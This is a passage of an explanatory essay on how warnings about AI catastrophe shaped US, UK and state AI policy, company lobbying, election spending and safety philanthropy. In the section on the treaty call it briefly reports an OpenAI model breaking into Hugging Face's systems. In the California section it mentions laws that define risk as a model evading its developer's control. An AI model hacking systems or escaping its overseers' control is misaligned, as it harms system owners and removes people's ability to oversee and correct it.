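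The race argument also doesn't always lead to light rules. Anthropic uses it to support export controls, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is also an argument about winning the race. In December 2025 Trump sided with Huang and allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip. The two companies use the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies, and each policy suits the company that proposes it, so the rivalry explains little about which policies they favor.

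The two framings can also combine. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that governments should take Anthropic's warning of September 2026 seriously, but should not use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

### From the Senate hearing to Bletchley

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models. Congress never created one, but that October President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached at the time.

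The computing-power threshold in Biden's order shows what kind of danger his officials had in mind. It makes sense only to someone who thinks that danger grows with a model's general ability and wants to be ready for models that don't exist yet. Computing power would be a strange way to decide which hiring software to regulate, since a small program can reject job applicants because of their race as easily as a large one. The order's provisions on present harms didn't depend on the threshold.

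A film influenced Biden, as did executives and campaigners. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

Britain provides the clearest link between a warning and a public institution. On October 26, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a new AI Safety Institute in a speech that quoted in full the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. But he had already promised £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute in April, before the Center published its warning. The warning helped him explain a testing institute, but he didn't use it to argue for a law and said he wouldn't rush to regulate.

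At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the third summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

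Official concern about AI fell between the Bletchley and Paris summits because different people were in power, even though AI improved a great deal in that time. The same warnings had more effect on Sunak and Biden than on Trump and Vance, which makes it hard to generalize about how AGI talk affects policy.

### California, New York and Illinois

State legislators wrote the first American laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that exceeded Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so some of the people behind the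 extinction statement also worked on the legislation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe but argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025.

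Under SB 53, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, one of the main fears in the 2023 warnings. But Newsom and the legislature had dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the special liability for disasters.

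New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million, about 0.003 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

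Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. California had earlier dropped this requirement.

The warnings influenced what these laws are about more than how strict they are. Without a widespread fear of catastrophe, legislators would be unlikely to have defined a law's scope by a model's computing power, or to have mentioned models escaping control. Many of the costly provisions were then removed because the industry opposed them and governors worried about losing companies. Illinois passed its law after Anthropic had shown what Claude Mythos Preview could do to software, so by then legislators were responding to demonstrated abilities as well as forecasts.

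### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI has often lobbied for weaker rules than its warnings would suggest. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had written, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Altman could consistently believe that GPT-3 was safe and that much more powerful models needed licences. But the European law was close to passing, and no American licensing law had been written yet.

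SB 1047 was a better test because it dealt with the catastrophic dangers that executives had warned about. OpenAI opposed it. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, although Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

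| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Altman signed | Amodei signed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed |
| Federal override of state laws | Asked for it in 2025 | Called it "too blunt", but later drafted a bill that would override many state laws |
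| Political donations | None to Leading the Future as a company, but its president and his wife gave $25 million | $40 million to Public First Action, not for use in elections |

In 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in place of state laws, which is much weaker than the licences Altman had requested two years earlier. OpenAI did not press for strict rules, so its preference for federal rules over state ones is harder to accept as a safety policy.

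Anthropic's lobbying matches its warnings better. It says it has supported transparency laws in several states. In July 2026 it argued that transparency was no longer enough and asked for mandatory tests, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to slow or block releases. Some of these rules would cost Anthropic money, but they would also cost its competitors money, which is why the accusation of regulatory capture persists. Anthropic's leaked federal bill also disappointed people who share its fears.

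### The treaty call and Trump's accord

The resignation of the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon in September 2026 prompted Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had been a senior minister under Keir Starmer, to call within days for a treaty on the development of superintelligence. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, quoted by City AM, Jones wrote that the debate ranged from fears about "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies' share sales. "Either way, governments must now step in," he concluded.

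His letter is direct evidence that the warnings mattered, because he cites them as the reason to act. He didn't need to believe them to do that. If politicians want to regulate AI companies whether or not the companies' warnings are honest, warnings are a risky form of advertising.

More than 70 British MPs and peers went further and asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). On September 28, in a written answer to a House of Lords question about international rules for superintelligence, a minister described Britain's work with other countries' testing institutes but didn't promise a treaty.

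Burnham took up part of the idea. On September 22, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted to broker an international agreement while Britain led the G20 group of large economies. By November 30, he was warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it and aiming for a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had emphasised protection over prohibition in September, urging countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

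United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres also cited insiders' warnings as a reason to act. He said nobody could ignore the concerns of people "on the frontlines" of AI, according to the Associated Press' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) likewise linked the UN's appeal to the uproar over the resignation.

But these politicians were also reacting to events. In July an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In his November warning, Burnham cited evidence that someone had used AI to help attack the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. Without such incidents, Coxon's resignation might have been covered only as technology news.

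The incidents' influence is clearer in the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also promised to ensure that their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than human extinction.

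Trump, who has called talk of a slowdown a hoax, described the accord as "morally binding". It has no legal penalties, though its text says Congress might later turn the steps into law. The warnings and the break-ins got Trump to discuss safety with the companies, but he used the same occasion to support building data centres quickly. He had also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

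### Election money on both sides

Both camps tried to influence the 2026 US midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the group also aims to punish legislators who push for state rules. Public First, the political network associated with Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards.

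| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Greg and Anna Brockman; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, whose gifts can't pay for election campaigns |
| Money raised | $125 million | More than $80 million by June 30, 2026, before Anthropic's second $20 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

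The first network's total comes from Koltai's Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) lists $75 million from the same donors, so the two reports must count different gifts or periods. The second network's total is its own claim, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). As a nonprofit, Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors.

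Anthropic restricted both of its gifts, which total $40 million, to policy work and public education. Axios (2026) reported that the company doubled its donation because of increasingly powerful models, including its own Mythos. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* questioned whether the pro-safeguards side had as much electoral power as people had believed. Still, money that pays for a group's policy staff can free other donations for campaigning. Amodei also personally gave $1 million, without that restriction, to a super PAC in the network.

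The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost in June, though the side supporting him had spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Leading the Future had helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

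By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the cycle. Most of the Republicans that either side supported in the closest races lost.

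Many of the advertisements never mentioned AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that groups with the same funder praised one candidate for fighting Trump's movement and another for belonging to it. The advertisements could have warned about losing to China if the industry had thought voters feared that. Public concern about AI may explain why many left it out. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September poll in which more than 75 percent of people had fears and concerns about AI's growth.

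Voters also opposed data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this opposition with helping to shape important races. That fits the surveys in which people respond more to nearby dangers than to extinction. The spending may still affect legislation if politicians avoid writing AI bills for fear of an $8 million campaign against them, but nobody can count bills that were not written because of it. The contest has also spread to state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

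The Brockmans' $25 million donation has attracted more criticism than most because Brockman publicly supports safety rules and signed Trump's accord. He wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". But Leading the Future has backed candidates who oppose what they call heavy-handed regulation of AI, and it intervened in at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the couple gave the $25 million personally. Rozen says they reportedly withdrew a pledge to give another $25 million. In October Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

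### Who pays for safety research

Fear of catastrophe affects philanthropy more directly than it affects law, because donors can act on their beliefs without persuading a majority. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded work on AI risk since 2015. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth more than $600 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

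Philanthropists gave an estimated total of a little over $100 million to AI safety research in 2024, more than half of it from Open Philanthropy. The total is probably higher now. By comparison, Amazon's capital spending averaged about $370 million a day in the third quarter of 2025, so it spent as much in roughly eight hours as philanthropists gave to AI safety research in all of 2024. Totals for safety funding are rough because donors classify grants differently and companies rarely publish what they spend on safety internally.

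Government institutes are small by the same standard. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best funded, has had a budget of around £66 million a year. Congress gave its American counterpart about $10 million for 2024. Governments have announced much larger sums for computing and research in the hope of economic growth, so even those that take the danger seriously spend more on developing AI than on testing it.

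Donors connected to AI companies could soon give far more than the older donors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the for-profit company. The stake was then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", which covers protection against AI's risks, but didn't say how much would go to each or by when. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. They haven't promised it all to AI safety, but after the share sale even a small part of it could exceed everything philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024.

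### Whether safety donors bought influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, some of which were working on AI rules. Two months later it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had played a key role in Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Critics objected that a few rich people had paid to make their fear of future catastrophe a government priority, ahead of problems such as discrimination.

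The complaint has some merit, because the order's reporting requirements for very large models closely matched what RAND's researchers recommended, and state legislators later borrowed the same threshold. Most accusations about lobbying rest on weaker evidence of influence. The match doesn't show that the advice was bad, or that Biden's officials wouldn't have reached a similar policy without it. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff that government departments worried about catastrophic risk had asked for the analysis.

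Defenders of the donors reply that industry spends far more. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though this covered all its lobbying, not only AI. OpenAI spent less than $2 million. These figures don't include the companies' trade associations or the think tanks they fund. But the spending is hard to compare directly because fellows and lobbyists do different work. A lobbyist argues to a senator's office on behalf of a client, while a fellow works in the office and may help write the bill. Fellows have no client, but they may have been selected for their beliefs.

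By 2026 the gap between the two sides had narrowed in elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. That is more than philanthropists gave to safety research in 2024. But the figure includes Anthropic's $40 million for the pro-safeguards side, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent to oppose regulation. The centre, which wants stricter limits on political money, objects to both sides' spending because it let a few wealthy donors choose the terms of the debate.

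Some safety donors also have financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. Grants from people who own AI shares can still pay for honest research, and a donor who expected to profit from silence about catastrophe would be unlikely to fund people who talk about it. The conflict of interest becomes more serious as Anthropic's founders begin to give away their fortunes, because a safety group that relies on their money may find it harder to say that Anthropic should stop.
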